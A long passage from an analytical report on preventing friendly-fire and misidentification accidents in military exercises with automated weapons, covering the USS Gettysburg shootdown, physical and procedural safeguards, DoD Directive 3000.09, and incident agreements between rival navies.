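| Link 16, a data network through which aircraft report their own position and identity | It failed repeatedly in the days and hours before, including for about three hours that evening |
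| The cruiser's main radar | The crew reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
| The radar of an E-2D Hawkeye, a warning aircraft overhead | It malfunctioned |

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) relays one account that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. Crews can come to see such a frequent fault as normal. While the jets were returning, a new watch took over in the cruiser's combat information center. Its members did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). They saw unknown contacts flying towards the carrier and mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

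Gettysburg fired at 23:25 UTC, early in the morning of December 22 in the Red Sea. The crew of the first F/A-18 saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second jet, which was also coming in to land. That missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

A military lawyer on the strike group's staff was among the first to notice something was wrong, when friendly symbols appeared on what the crew had labelled a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the battle for the strike group did not order anyone to cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches had taken about a minute. If the cruiser had kept firing at that pace, it could have launched three or four more missiles before anyone told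 its crew to stop.

Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They also thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. The first finding is easier to accept, because people had time to ask where the returning jets were before the first launch, while the admiral then had about a minute to realise what had happened and get an order through to the cruiser. Hawley's warning about hindsight applies here too.

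Some of the crew may have known that the jet was friendly. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain of three Aegis cruisers, described what they knew in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary published by Station HYPO in February 2025, months before the official report. He relied on people who knew parts of the story, so his details are less certain than the report's. According to Eyer, one operator on Gettysburg received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing reduced the radar's coverage. When the radar found the jet again, the crew labelled it a hostile missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer. Somebody on the carrier also said over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

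In its summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that people did not keep speaking up until somebody corrected the mistake. Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*.

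How much of the fault was technical is harder to determine. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but also describes the IFF and radar malfunctions. "Mechanical failures" may mean broken parts and exclude bad software. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. According to Eyer, the missile system automatically interrogates a target before launch and will not fire if it receives a valid reply. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on the same IFF equipment that had already misled the crew.

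Under the definitions used here, the Gettysburg case falls between an accidental engagement and a misjudged threat. The software apparently labeled the contact "unknown", and people then judged it to be a missile. Eyer thinks the cruiser's orders that night amounted to "weapons free", which would have made an "unknown" label nearly as dangerous as a "hostile" one.

The investigation's findings on preparation are the most relevant to exercises. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and it took no part in planning that night's strikes. The ships were supposed to train together at sea for ten days before the deployment, but a shortage of refuelling ships cut this to two. One member of the group told investigators that they had to tick off each item and move on, and never had a chance to say that something didn't work and try something else. The whole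 group belonged to one navy and used the same equipment and language.

### Mistakes that need little automation

People also misidentify aircraft when no automatic mode is involved. On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz during the war with Iran. US Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. The pilot ejected and was rescued. An official suggested to The New York Times that a second F-16 had locked on to the jet by mistake while trying to intercept an Iranian cruise missile, according to Anews' *US military probes possible friendly fire in F-16 crash* (2026). The full investigation is still open.

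A jet chasing a missile has to fly close to it, which makes the two hard to tell apart. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that an American official told CNN near-fratricides had been common in the strait for this reason. The remark is anonymous and includes no number. If it is true, pilots and controllers have presumably been catching many of these mistakes in time, so supervision probably works more often than a list of shootdowns suggests.

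In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s within minutes. All the aircrew survived. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) reported a few days later that most people suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, while anonymous sources had blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. The difference matters because a pilot who attacked three allied jets in a row would have made a human error three times, whereas a Patriot battery might have repeated a single wrong classification. Either way, the mistake was between close partners who used American equipment and training.

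In February 2026, an American laser shot down a US border agency drone over Texas. This incident is closer to exercise conditions because it happened in peacetime and over friendly territory. Even an attentive operator with plenty of time may fail to recognise a friendly drone if nobody has told them it will be there.

### The cost of holding fire

Supervisors can also err by waiting. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. Early reports said that the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone due back at about the same time. Other accounts suggested that it flew too low for them to detect, so they may not have misidentified it. Even so, crews hear about such attacks and know that holding fire can kill people.

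A careful crew might fire at a contact that is probably friendly, because letting a real missile through could kill more people than shooting down a friendly jet. Suppose the missile would kill 30 sailors and shooting down the jet would kill two airmen. Counting only lives, firing is the better choice whenever the chance that the contact is a missile exceeds 2 in 32, or about 6%. Most of the contacts fired on under this rule could therefore be friendly, even if the captain applied it correctly every time.

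In a drill far from any enemy, the chance that an unknown contact is a real missile may be one in a million, and under the same rule the crew should hold fire. But the crew may apply its wartime threshold, because the point of the drill is to practise as if the threat were real. Close to a rival's forces, a real attack is more likely, but a wrong shot would also do more harm. The calculation then gives no clear answer, and a supervisor has no time to work it out anyway.

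### Which of a supervisor's needs an exercise meets

Time is the easiest need to quantify. A contact that appears 25 kilometres from a ship and approaches at 250 metres a second will arrive in 100 seconds. If the ship has to fire before the contact is within 10 kilometres, the supervisor has 60 seconds. Noticing the problem might take 20 seconds and asking a question over the radio another 30, so there is time for one such check but not two. If the contact first appears at 5 kilometres, it will arrive in 20 seconds, which is too soon for the supervisor to finish even one check.

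Exercise organisers can give supervisors more time than they would have in war, because they decide where friendly aircraft fly and how far away they start. They can add little time when a close-in gun is in automatic mode. How a target is labelled also affects how much time a crew thinks it has. A crew that believes a slow aircraft is a fast missile will hurry even if the aircraft is still minutes away.

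A supervisor also needs information that doesn't come from the system they are supervising. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a label and an IFF check, neither of which was enough to distinguish a missile from an aircraft with a broken transponder. The crew of Gettysburg had more sources, but most of them came through the same ship's computers. Independent information should be easier to get in an exercise than in a war, because the control staff should know where every participant is supposed to be and can tell a crew by voice that the contact to the north is an ally's drone. This helps only if the control staff know about the drone and the exercise's own jamming hasn't blocked the voice circuit.

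In Gettysburg's strike group, the admiral and the officer supervising the battle both had the authority to order the cruiser to stop, but neither did so in time. An exercise's control staff can also order a halt, but in a coalition that works only if a captain from another navy obeys at once, without asking why.

Practice is the hardest to supply in advance, because crews come to exercises to get it. On the first morning of a coalition drill, the participants may know each other less well than Gettysburg and Truman did after two days of training together. They should improve over the following days if the organisers leave time to repeat what went wrong. What they practise also matters. Patriot crews had drilled for years before 2003, mostly in how to engage quickly. An operator who spends a week approving simulated shots, nearly all of them correct within the scenario, learns to approve unless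 the exercise also includes some tracks that the computer has labelled wrongly. The operator must not know beforehand which ones.

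## Safeguards a military can apply in its own exercises

Even a well-trained supervisor will miss some wrong labels, so organisers need safeguards that work even when nobody notices the mistake. The most reliable ones make the weapon unable to do harm, whatever its software outputs, while most others depend on information that can be wrong.

### Weapons that cannot fire

A software training mode is not enough on its own, as the Taiwanese patrol ship's accident showed. Most modern naval guns and missiles fire on an electric signal, so the crew can also physically break the firing circuit by pulling out a plug, or by turning a key that a safety officer then takes away. The crew can then engage simulated targets at the console without any signal reaching the weapon. This would have stopped the Saratoga's missiles from firing, even though the people at the launcher thought the order was real.

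Separation usually fails for mundane reasons, such as someone refitting the plug for a live shoot and forgetting to remove it, or a technician bypassing it to run a test. Current can also reach the weapon by another path. In 1982 a Danish Harpoon launched although nobody had turned the launch key. A ship exercising in the Taiwan Strait, unlike one off Hawaii, might face a real attack, so it can't leave its defences disconnected. If refitting the plug takes 90 seconds and a missile arrives in 60, the ship is defenceless.

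An inert warhead contains ballast instead of explosive, so the weapon handles normally but does less damage. It doesn't reduce the chance of hitting the wrong target, and the impact can still kill. A 500-kilogram missile travelling at 300 metres a second has as much kinetic energy as the energy in about five kilograms of TNT, and the Taiwanese missile killed a man without exploding. Crews can also mistake a live round for an inert one and load it.

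### Limits built into the weapon

If a weapon has to stay live for part of an exercise, designers and planners can still give it a boundary outside which it won't attack, a time at which it disarms itself, and a list of permitted targets. The benefit of the time limit is the easiest to estimate. In the model of wandering boats, the number of encounters is proportional to the time the weapon is armed, so arming it for one hour instead of ten removes nine tenths of the encounters in which it could do harm.

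Each limit relies on a measurement. The boundary needs a correct position, and the time limit needs a correct clock and agreement on the time zone. A list of permitted targets relies on the same classifier that may be making the mistake. If the software mistakes an ally's boat for a target boat, a rule that it may attack only target boats gives no protection.

Many small drones carry no IFF transponder, because it adds weight and cost and holds secret codes that an enemy could recover from the wreckage. One substitute is to have each drone's controller report the drone's position over a network. Ukraine does something like this in wartime with its battlefield software, Delta, which CSIS describes as keeping drones out of one another's way and telling friend from foe in a force that fields around 400 types of drone. But Ukraine is one country with one system. The American services are each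 building their own version, and drone makers supply separate control software, so a coalition would probably begin with several incompatible networks. Another substitute, for exercises only, is a cheap beacon without secret codes. An enemy could copy it, but that hardly matters if no enemy is near.

Designers decide in advance what an uncrewed system does when its radio link fails. For an armed boat in a drill, the safest choice is usually to disarm and then stop. This prevents an attack that nobody can call off, but the stopped boat may lie in another ship's path. If it returns to a recovery point instead, it may cross another vessel's lane. The software also needs a time limit after which it treats a silent link as lost. With a 30-second limit, a boat travelling at 40 km/h covers about 330 metres with nobody in control. A shorter limit causes more false alarms, and crews may respond by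 lengthening it.

**Termination on command.** On test ranges, a safety officer can often destroy a stray missile or cut a drone's engine by sending a signal to a separate receiver aboard. This is one of the few safeguards that still work after launch. It fails if the officer doesn't recognise the problem in time or if jamming blocks the signal. Some systems therefore terminate when they lose the signal, but jamming used in the exercise can then bring them down onto people below. Self-destruct mechanisms can also fail, as may have happened with the S-200 missile that hit Flight 1812. Hall warns that an attacker who breaks into an autonomous weapon's software might disable it or take it over, and a remote stop command gives that attacker another way to break in.

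A small blocking program, separate from the targeting software, can check every command to fire against a few rules, such as never firing on certain bearings or within 500 metres of a friendly position. Engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a classifier. If it has twelve yes-or-no inputs, for example, there are only 4,096 possible combinations, and a computer can try them all. The program can stop a wrong shot whatever caused the targeting software to choose it. But it can't stop a wrong shot that breaks none of its rules, and it offers little protection if it relies on the same faulty data as the targeting software. Crews may also switch it off after it blocks a few legitimate shots.

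An event log records what the sensors received, how the software labelled it, which mode the weapon was in and what the operator did. It can't prevent the accident it records, but it lets investigators settle disputes like the one over how automatic the Cheng Kung's gun was. It is less useful if the ships' clocks aren't synchronized or an ally withholds its log to protect its targeting methods. Some systems may have no monitoring. Congressional auditors surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and officials on three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

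### Rules for the people around the weapon

Several procedural safeguards are simple enough for a table.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Control staff who know the whole plan, watch every side and can halt the drill | Surprises that no single crew could foresee | They miss a late change, have too much to watch, or pass one error to everybody |
| Separate lanes and altitudes | Most chance encounters between parties | A craft leaves its lane, or the scenario requires the parties to meet |
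| Slow rehearsal with mixed crews and disconnected weapons | Misunderstood phrases, like "arm and tune" aboard Saratoga | Organisers cut it to save time, or the people who rehearsed are asleep when it matters |
| Near-miss reports, without punishment, that reach every ship the same evening | The same mistake the next day | Crews keep quiet to protect a career or a secret, or send more reports than anyone can read |

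Danger areas keep people away from places a weapon could hit. Calculating one for a gun is mostly geometry. If the gun's shells can travel 6 kilometres and it can turn all the way round, the danger area is a circle of 113 square kilometres. A mechanical stop that limits the gun to a 40-degree arc shrinks this to about 13 square kilometres.

A weapon that searches for its own target is much harder to contain. A drone that flies at 100 km/h for two and a half hours can reach any point within 250 kilometres, an area of nearly 200,000 square kilometres, and no organiser can clear that much sea. Limiting the danger area then depends on the drone's software boundary, which may itself fail. Organisers can instead give the drone only enough fuel or battery for ten minutes of flight, which reduces the area to under 900 square kilometres without relying on software.

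Keeping every live weapon at a restrictive control status, such as "weapons hold," throughout the exercise stops crews from firing at contacts merely because they can't identify them. This safeguard fails when a crew confuses the real status with the simulated one. The status also restricts only people, so it has no effect on a gun in automatic mode until somebody switches the gun to manual. The standby rule for Patriot launchers failed in 2003 for a similar reason.

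A common word to stop firing can prevent a second shot after a mistaken first one. Allies have to agree on the word because similar phrases can have different meanings. In American air defence, "cease fire" lets missiles already in flight continue to their targets, while "hold fire" tells the crew to destroy them. Neither means the same as "weapons hold". The agreed word should sound unlike anything in the scenario, or crews may think it is part of the exercise. Someone at each automatic weapon also has to act on the order, which takes seconds. Control staff could avoid that delay with a data signal that disconnects the firing circuits directly, though jamming can block it as easily as a spoken order.

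During a software freeze, nobody installs a new version between the last joint rehearsal and the end of the drill, so the crews face the behaviour they rehearsed with. The freeze has to cover target libraries and maps too, since a new library can change what a weapon attacks even when the code stays the same. It also has to bind the manufacturer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs American agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

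A freeze leaves known faults in place. If engineers find a dangerous one, a sensible exception is to install the correction but keep that weapon disconnected until the crews have rehearsed again. Code review can't replace this precaution. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon instruction in force since September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. That review should catch some bad changes, but an allied crew won't learn from it how the weapon now behaves.

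### One boat and five barriers

Suppose navies A, B and C drill together. A's frigate has its automatic gun loaded for a live shoot at cheap target boats. The boats carry no beacons, so the crew recognises them by the direction and time of their approach. B's ship is practising spoofing satellite navigation. C has sent an unarmed drone boat to film the shoot from a lane to the south.

B's false signal accidentally reaches C's boat, which computes that it is 3 kilometres south of its true position. The boat steers north to correct this, leaves its lane and heads towards the frigate while reporting that it is still in the lane. It arrives from about the expected direction a few minutes before the next target is due, and the gun's software labels it a target.

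| Barrier | Source of its information | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Software that stops C's boat outside its lane | The boat's computed position | The boat keeps going, because that position is inside the lane |
| Control staff | A shared display that shows reported positions | They see the boat where it belongs |
| Shared identification data | The same display | The friendly symbol is 3 km from the real boat, so the contact near the frigate looks unidentified |
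| The gun's no-fire zone around friends | The same display | The zone surrounds the symbol, not the boat |
| The operator's call to control | The same display, seen by someone else | Control replies that nothing friendly is there |

At 40 km/h the boat takes four and a half minutes to close from 5 kilometres to 2, which gives the operator time to make every check the procedure demands. The checks fail because all five depend on the same wrong position. The error can also spread if the frigate sends its label to the network. B's crew will then see a "target" at the same spot and may take it for independent confirmation, although it comes from the same software.

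A safety officer on deck saves the boat. The officer holds the firing key and has orders not to turn it before seeing the orange panel that every target boat carries. Looking directly at C's boat, the officer sees a camera mast and no panel. Fog would remove this safeguard too, so the rule has to be that the gun doesn't fire unless the officer has seen the panel. An IFF transponder would also have helped, because its reply comes from the boat's actual position, but this boat was too small to carry one.

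Because the five barriers share a source, they are much more likely to fail together. Suppose each fails 1 time in 10 for reasons of its own. If they were independent, all five would fail together once in 100,000 such encounters. But if the reported position is badly wrong 1 time in 1,000, and all five fail whenever it is, the combined chance is about 1 in 1,000. Making each barrier ten times more reliable in itself would hardly change that figure. Adding a lookout who does not rely on the reported position would cut it to about 1 in 10,000, even if the lookout misses 1 wrong boat in 10 and so is no more reliable than the other barriers.

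Planners can look for this problem before a drill by listing the source of each barrier's information. They should count barriers that share a source as one barrier.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to American weapons used in exercises. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. An armed boat whose radio has failed can't get that input, so the directive requires it to break off. The weapon's controls must also be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and make clear how to switch functions on and off.

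Before a weapon enters service, testers have to check its hardware and software, try it in realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. Changes made after the initial operational tests need testing to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. Testers also look for new "operating states", and a change in how the system moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. Training and live fire are arguably two such states, in which case testers should examine any update that changes how a gun switches between them.

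The directive also calls for monitoring to identify when a change in the weapon's surroundings requires more testing. A first drill with a new ally's boats could count as such a change, though this example isn't in the directive.

Its limits matter more for exercises than for war. It doesn't cover unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance boat whose bad report leads a gun to the wrong target. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt from the most senior review, as long as they attack objects and not people. Guns like Phalanx, which were involved in the El Paso, Cheng Kung and Yuugiri accidents, fit that description. The exemption is understandable for weapons with decades of service, and they still have to pass the tests. But it means the officials who scrutinise novel weapons need not review a type with one of the worst public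 records in drills. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

The 2023 text still seems to be current in early December 2026. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the latest revision. The White House memorandum of June 5 set a September 3 deadline for an update and requires annual reviews after that. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and no new version seems to have appeared in public since. The same article argued for tighter definitions instead of an overhaul, because people routinely confuse terms like "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which could lead to dangerous oversights. An exercise planner who confuses them might expect a person to approve each shot when that person can only step in to stop the weapon.

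Other American rules have changed in the meantime, mostly to speed up approvals. On September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may no longer repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials can also grant interim approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the dangers of both delay and using the weapon. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon had since reissued its counter-drone guidance.

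The rule is reasonable, since repeating an identical review probably adds little safety, but its effect on exercises depends on what officials count as the same use. Guarding an American base, where few friendly drones fly, differs from defending a ship among three allies' drones. If officials treat the two as one use, a military could bring anti-drone weapons to a coalition exercise without anyone having asked how they distinguish allied drones from enemy ones.

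### A list of 565 questions

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, lists 565 questions about the risks of autonomous weapons, grouped into 13 categories. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen identified the risks from hundreds of documents by both supporters and opponents of these weapons. Procurement officials can rewrite a question as a contract requirement, and commanders can use the questions as a checklist before an operation.

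An exercise planner could start with the categories that a drill is most likely to upset:

- **Command and control** covers the loss of control over a system and the ability to deactivate it. The planner would ask what each boat does when the drill's own jamming cuts its link.
- **Mission duration and geographic extent** concerns whether a mission lasts so long or ranges so far that the original risk assessment no longer holds. A drill that runs two days over schedule could do that.
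- **Standard semantics and concepts** deals with shared vocabulary, which in a coalition includes the word to stop firing.
- **Degree of autonomy** is about adjusting how much the system does by itself, so the planner would ask who may switch a gun to automatic and who has to know.
- **Operational audit logs** would lead the planner to ask whether the allies' logs use the same clock.

(The examples are illustrations of how the categories apply to a drill, not questions from the study.)

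Answering the whole list of questions for every drill would take too long. A drill with three types of weapon would need 1,695 answers, which at ten minutes each is about seven weeks of full-time work. Most questions about a weapon's design need answering only once, by the country that owns it. The planner can then concentrate on the questions whose answers change with the place, the partners and the scenario. "We don't know" should count as a bad answer, and the function it concerns should stay off until somebody finds out.

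The categories mostly describe one system and the people responsible for it, but many of the dangers in a drill come from how two systems interact. Six kinds of boat and gun make 15 pairs, and the planner would have to add questions about each pair. A high score can also mislead, because 564 good answers don't make up for one bad answer about the firing circuit.

Stumborg and colleagues recommended making such checklists part of military doctrine and planning. Otherwise, planners may use them only when they have time. KJZZ reports that four of the ten officials in the auditors' survey said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines for responsible AI, though some projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

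### Does a restricted drill still teach anything?

Military officers can fairly object that restrictions like these make training unrealistic. If every friendly boat stays in its lane, nobody jams anything and the guns cannot fire, operators learn to trust the labels on their screens and to expect no surprises, so a safer exercise could lead to more deaths later.

The argument is stronger for autonomous weapons because so few people have experience with them. CSIS wants the American military to start experimenting with autonomy in its own training and exercises now, and says indefinite caution is "not a neutral posture" because Russia is learning from each engagement in Ukraine. According to NDTV, the American targeting guidance of April 2026 says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. Troops would need to practise with them first. Hall adds that forces won't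 use a weapon they don't trust, and that one way to build trust is to demonstrate in training that the weapon works.

Some restrictions limit training less than others. Most of what a crew needs to learn about misidentification comes from the steps before the shot, when a track appears, the software labels it, an ally disagrees and somebody has to decide. The crew can practice all of these at full speed with the firing circuit disconnected. The software can even choose its own targets while a log records each time the gun would have fired and at what, so the crew can review the results that evening.

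Disconnecting the guns also lets organisers make the rest of the drill harder. They can mix the lanes, jam the links, switch off a few transponders and send in unannounced boats. They could not responsibly do any of this around a live automatic gun. If a two-week exercise includes 100 hours of manoeuvres and the guns need to be live for only two of them, keeping them disconnected for the rest removes 98% of the exposure to live weapons without reducing practice with the software. This also fits CSIS's case, which rests on learning in places the United States controls and on studying how autonomous systems behave and fail.

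Crews need live ammunition to practise some skills, such as clearing a jammed gun or coping with noise and fear. They can do this with few units present and nobody else's boats nearby. A harder problem is that people may approve shots carelessly when they know the gun can't fire. Scoring each wrong approval as a lost ship and telling the captain would probably help, but it wouldn't fully replace knowing that the gun will fire.

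Switching weapons between disconnected and live is itself risky. Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 changeovers, a crew mistakenly leaves a weapon live that everyone believes is safe. If 20 ships connect and disconnect their guns once a day for 14 days, they make 560 changeovers, and the chance of at least one such mistake is about 43%. If the organisers schedule all live firing in a single block, the ships make 40 changeovers and the chance falls to about 4%. Ships that drill within reach of a rival can't follow that schedule, because they may need their guns at any moment. They have to keep live weapons alongside simulated targets throughout the exercise, so their safety depends more on the weaker barriers, and partly on what the rival does.

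## Rules between rival militaries

Planners cannot order a rival's warship to stay away from an exercise on the high seas. How the rival behaves there depends on its own orders and on what the two governments have agreed. Most such agreements are confidence-building measures, which are steps that governments take by agreement or unilaterally to prevent misunderstanding between their militaries. Governments may share information, invite observers to a drill, accept common rules for when their forces meet, or hold some forces back. Diplomats wrote nearly all existing measures with crewed ships and aircraft in mind.

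### What navies have already agreed

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews regularly harassed one another at sea, sometimes to the point of collision. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972 to stop this. It requires ships to keep clear of each other and signal what they are about to do. Crews may not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, and pilots may not fly mock attacks. The navies also agreed to warn mariners by radio, normally three to five days ahead, of live firing and other planned activities on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft.

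Russia inherited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement with the United States when the Soviet Union broke up, and neither side seems to have withdrawn from it. But the agreement defines a ship as having a crew under naval discipline, and it covers only "manned" aircraft. Before the Reaper collision of March 2023, Russian pilots dumped fuel and flew in front of the drone. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, points out that this would have violated the agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew.

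In 2014, the United States, China and other members of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular meeting of the region's navies, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It gives crews common signals and radio procedures and lists actions a prudent commander avoids, such as pointing a fire-control radar at another ship. The code mentions uncrewed aircraft, but it doesn't count uncrewed vessels as warships and offers no way to communicate with them. It is still in use and remains voluntary. It covers only navies, although coast guards do much of the close manoeuvring around Taiwan's outlying islands.

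The United States and China also have their own rules of behaviour, set out in a 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and a 2015 supplement on encounters between aircraft. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the memorandum's definition of a "military vessel", which refers to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the 2014 code, seems to exclude uncrewed systems. The convention's definition of a warship requires an officer in command and a crew under military discipline.

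The memorandum tells commanders not to shine a laser at the other side's personnel, but it doesn't tell them to avoid blinding a drone boat's cameras or jamming its control link. It also forbids boarding or salvaging the other side's military vessels without consent, but that rule may not protect a drone boat that doesn't count as a military vessel. In December 2016, a Chinese naval crew took an American underwater drone out of the sea off the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. The 2015 supplement is ambiguous about how an uncrewed aircraft should avoid a collision and gives little guidance on what two uncrewed aircraft should do when they meet.

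Both governments seem to consider these rules still in effect. China suspended the regular talks about them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them in 2024.

The international collision regulations underlie all these agreements and apply to warships too. They require a proper lookout, which is hard to interpret for a boat with nobody aboard. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes that legal scholars still debate whether an uncrewed platform is a vessel at all. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization planned voluntary guidance on autonomous ships for 2025 and a mandatory version for 2028, but has since pushed the mandatory version back to 2032.

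Taiwan is not a member of the naval symposium and has no comparable agreement with China. The Chinese and Taiwanese crews who sailed side by side in December 2025 therefore had few shared rules to rely on beyond the general rules of seamanship.

### Notice of a drill

In Europe, governments notify one another of military exercises mainly under the Vienna Document, a political commitment among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The current version, from 2011, requires a state to give 42 days' notice of a land exercise that involves at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and to invite observers to larger ones. Snap drills, which are held without warning the troops involved, are exempt from the advance notice.

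The Vienna Document's thresholds fit uncrewed forces badly, since a drill with 2,000 people and 1,000 armed drones could stay below all of them. The document also covers activity at sea only when it is part of an exercise on land, so a purely naval drill in the Baltic falls outside it. It has largely stopped working between the countries that most need it. Russia did not answer Ukraine's formal request in February 2022 to explain its troops near the border, and after the invasion it stopped taking part in the yearly exchange of military data. The other states still use the document among themselves.

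Navigation warnings have survived much better because everyone who sails or flies depends on them. A navy that plans to fire asks the coordinator for that part of the ocean to broadcast the danger area and the hours, and aviation authorities send pilots a similar notice. The system works every day, including between rivals. Its weakness is that governments can give notice very late. In February 2025, Australian air traffic controllers first learned of a Chinese live-fire drill in the Tasman Sea from an airline pilot who had heard the warships' radio warning. In December 2025, China gave a day's notice of its rocket fire near Taiwan, well short of the three to five days in the 1972 agreement, which doesn't bind China.

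A navigation warning gives a place and time to avoid, but it also leaves out most of what a rival's crew would need to know about automated weapons. It normally doesn't include how many drone boats will be in the area, what they will do if they lose their radio link, or which ships will have guns in automatic mode. Navies could add some of this without a new treaty, though it would reveal something about their tactics to a rival.

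### An incidents agreement for machines

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in their 2021 CNAS paper that countries negotiate an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave around other countries' forces, create a hotline for incidents, and have countries share advance information about deployments in disputed areas. They wanted to help other militaries predict what such a system would do and to reduce doubt about whether a person intended its actions. The agreement would have to be written but need not be legally binding.

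Besides the 1972 agreement, they drew on maritime prize law, which from the 12th century regulated how ships could attack, search and seize one another in wartime. A captain months from home acted without new orders, much as an autonomous boat does, and the rules made that behaviour more predictable. But prize law broke down in the First World War, when submarines couldn't follow it without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. The rules didn't adapt, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule that makes an autonomous weapon much less useful may fail in the same way, so the best rules are those each side would follow for its own benefit.

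The defence analyst Lauren Kahn took up the idea in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023. Kahn also used the 1972 agreement as the model, but wanted a version written for autonomous systems because the existing rules assume human crews. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's military, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, and cited the same Cold War example.

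Horowitz and Scharre suggest that if no agreement is possible, a country could still announce how its own systems will behave. For example, it could say that its autonomous boats will never fire first but will return fire. If every country adopted this "shoot-second" rule, no autonomous boat would start an exchange of fire.

A rule of firing only when fired upon prevents accidental fights only if the boats can detect when they have been shot at. A live-fire drill is full of splashes, flashes and radar signals that resemble an attack. Suppose two rivals' boats meet 500 times, and each boat mistakenly detects an attack once in 10,000 meetings. That gives 1,000 opportunities for the mistake and about a 10% chance that a boat opens fire because of it. The other boat would then correctly return fire under the same rule, so one error would lead to an exchange of fire. For a boat with nobody aboard,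 "never fire without a person's approval" would be a safer rule to announce during a drill, since nobody would die if the boat were lost.

Horowitz and Scharre also propose marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or a radio signal to show how autonomous they are. They warn that a country may have reason to lie, and that even an honest signal can mislead because a system's own operators sometimes misunderstand what mode it is in. They also suggest that countries publish how they test military AI without revealing what it can do, but good testing methods could help a rival field more effective weapons.

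### Shugart's ladder

Shugart's proposal is more detailed and assumes less trust. As a first step, the United States could declare on its own that its uncrewed ships and aircraft will follow the 2014 and 2015 rules and the code for unplanned encounters as if they had crews. Ideally, other countries that use the code would make the same declaration at the same time. The CNAS paper names nine candidates, including Japan, Australia and Indonesia. The declaration would reserve the right to suspend the measures at any time. Shugart concedes that China might become more suspicious if the United States moved first.

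The next step is for American and Chinese officials to use their existing maritime talks to add a few words extending the current rules to uncrewed systems. Both sides would promise to follow international guidance as far as practicable until the world's maritime and aviation bodies finish revising it.

They would attempt a fuller agreement only after that. It would set radio frequencies for crewed ships to communicate with uncrewed ones, and forbid both sides from blinding an uncrewed craft's navigation sensors or interfering with its control system. It would also ban both sides from putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear ban at any time.

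The ban on interference would complicate exercises, because both militaries practise jamming, which can also affect boats other than the intended targets. A workable ban would probably have to forbid deliberate jamming of the other side's craft and require each military to give notice of the frequencies and hours of its jamming drills. Militaries may be unwilling to reveal those details.

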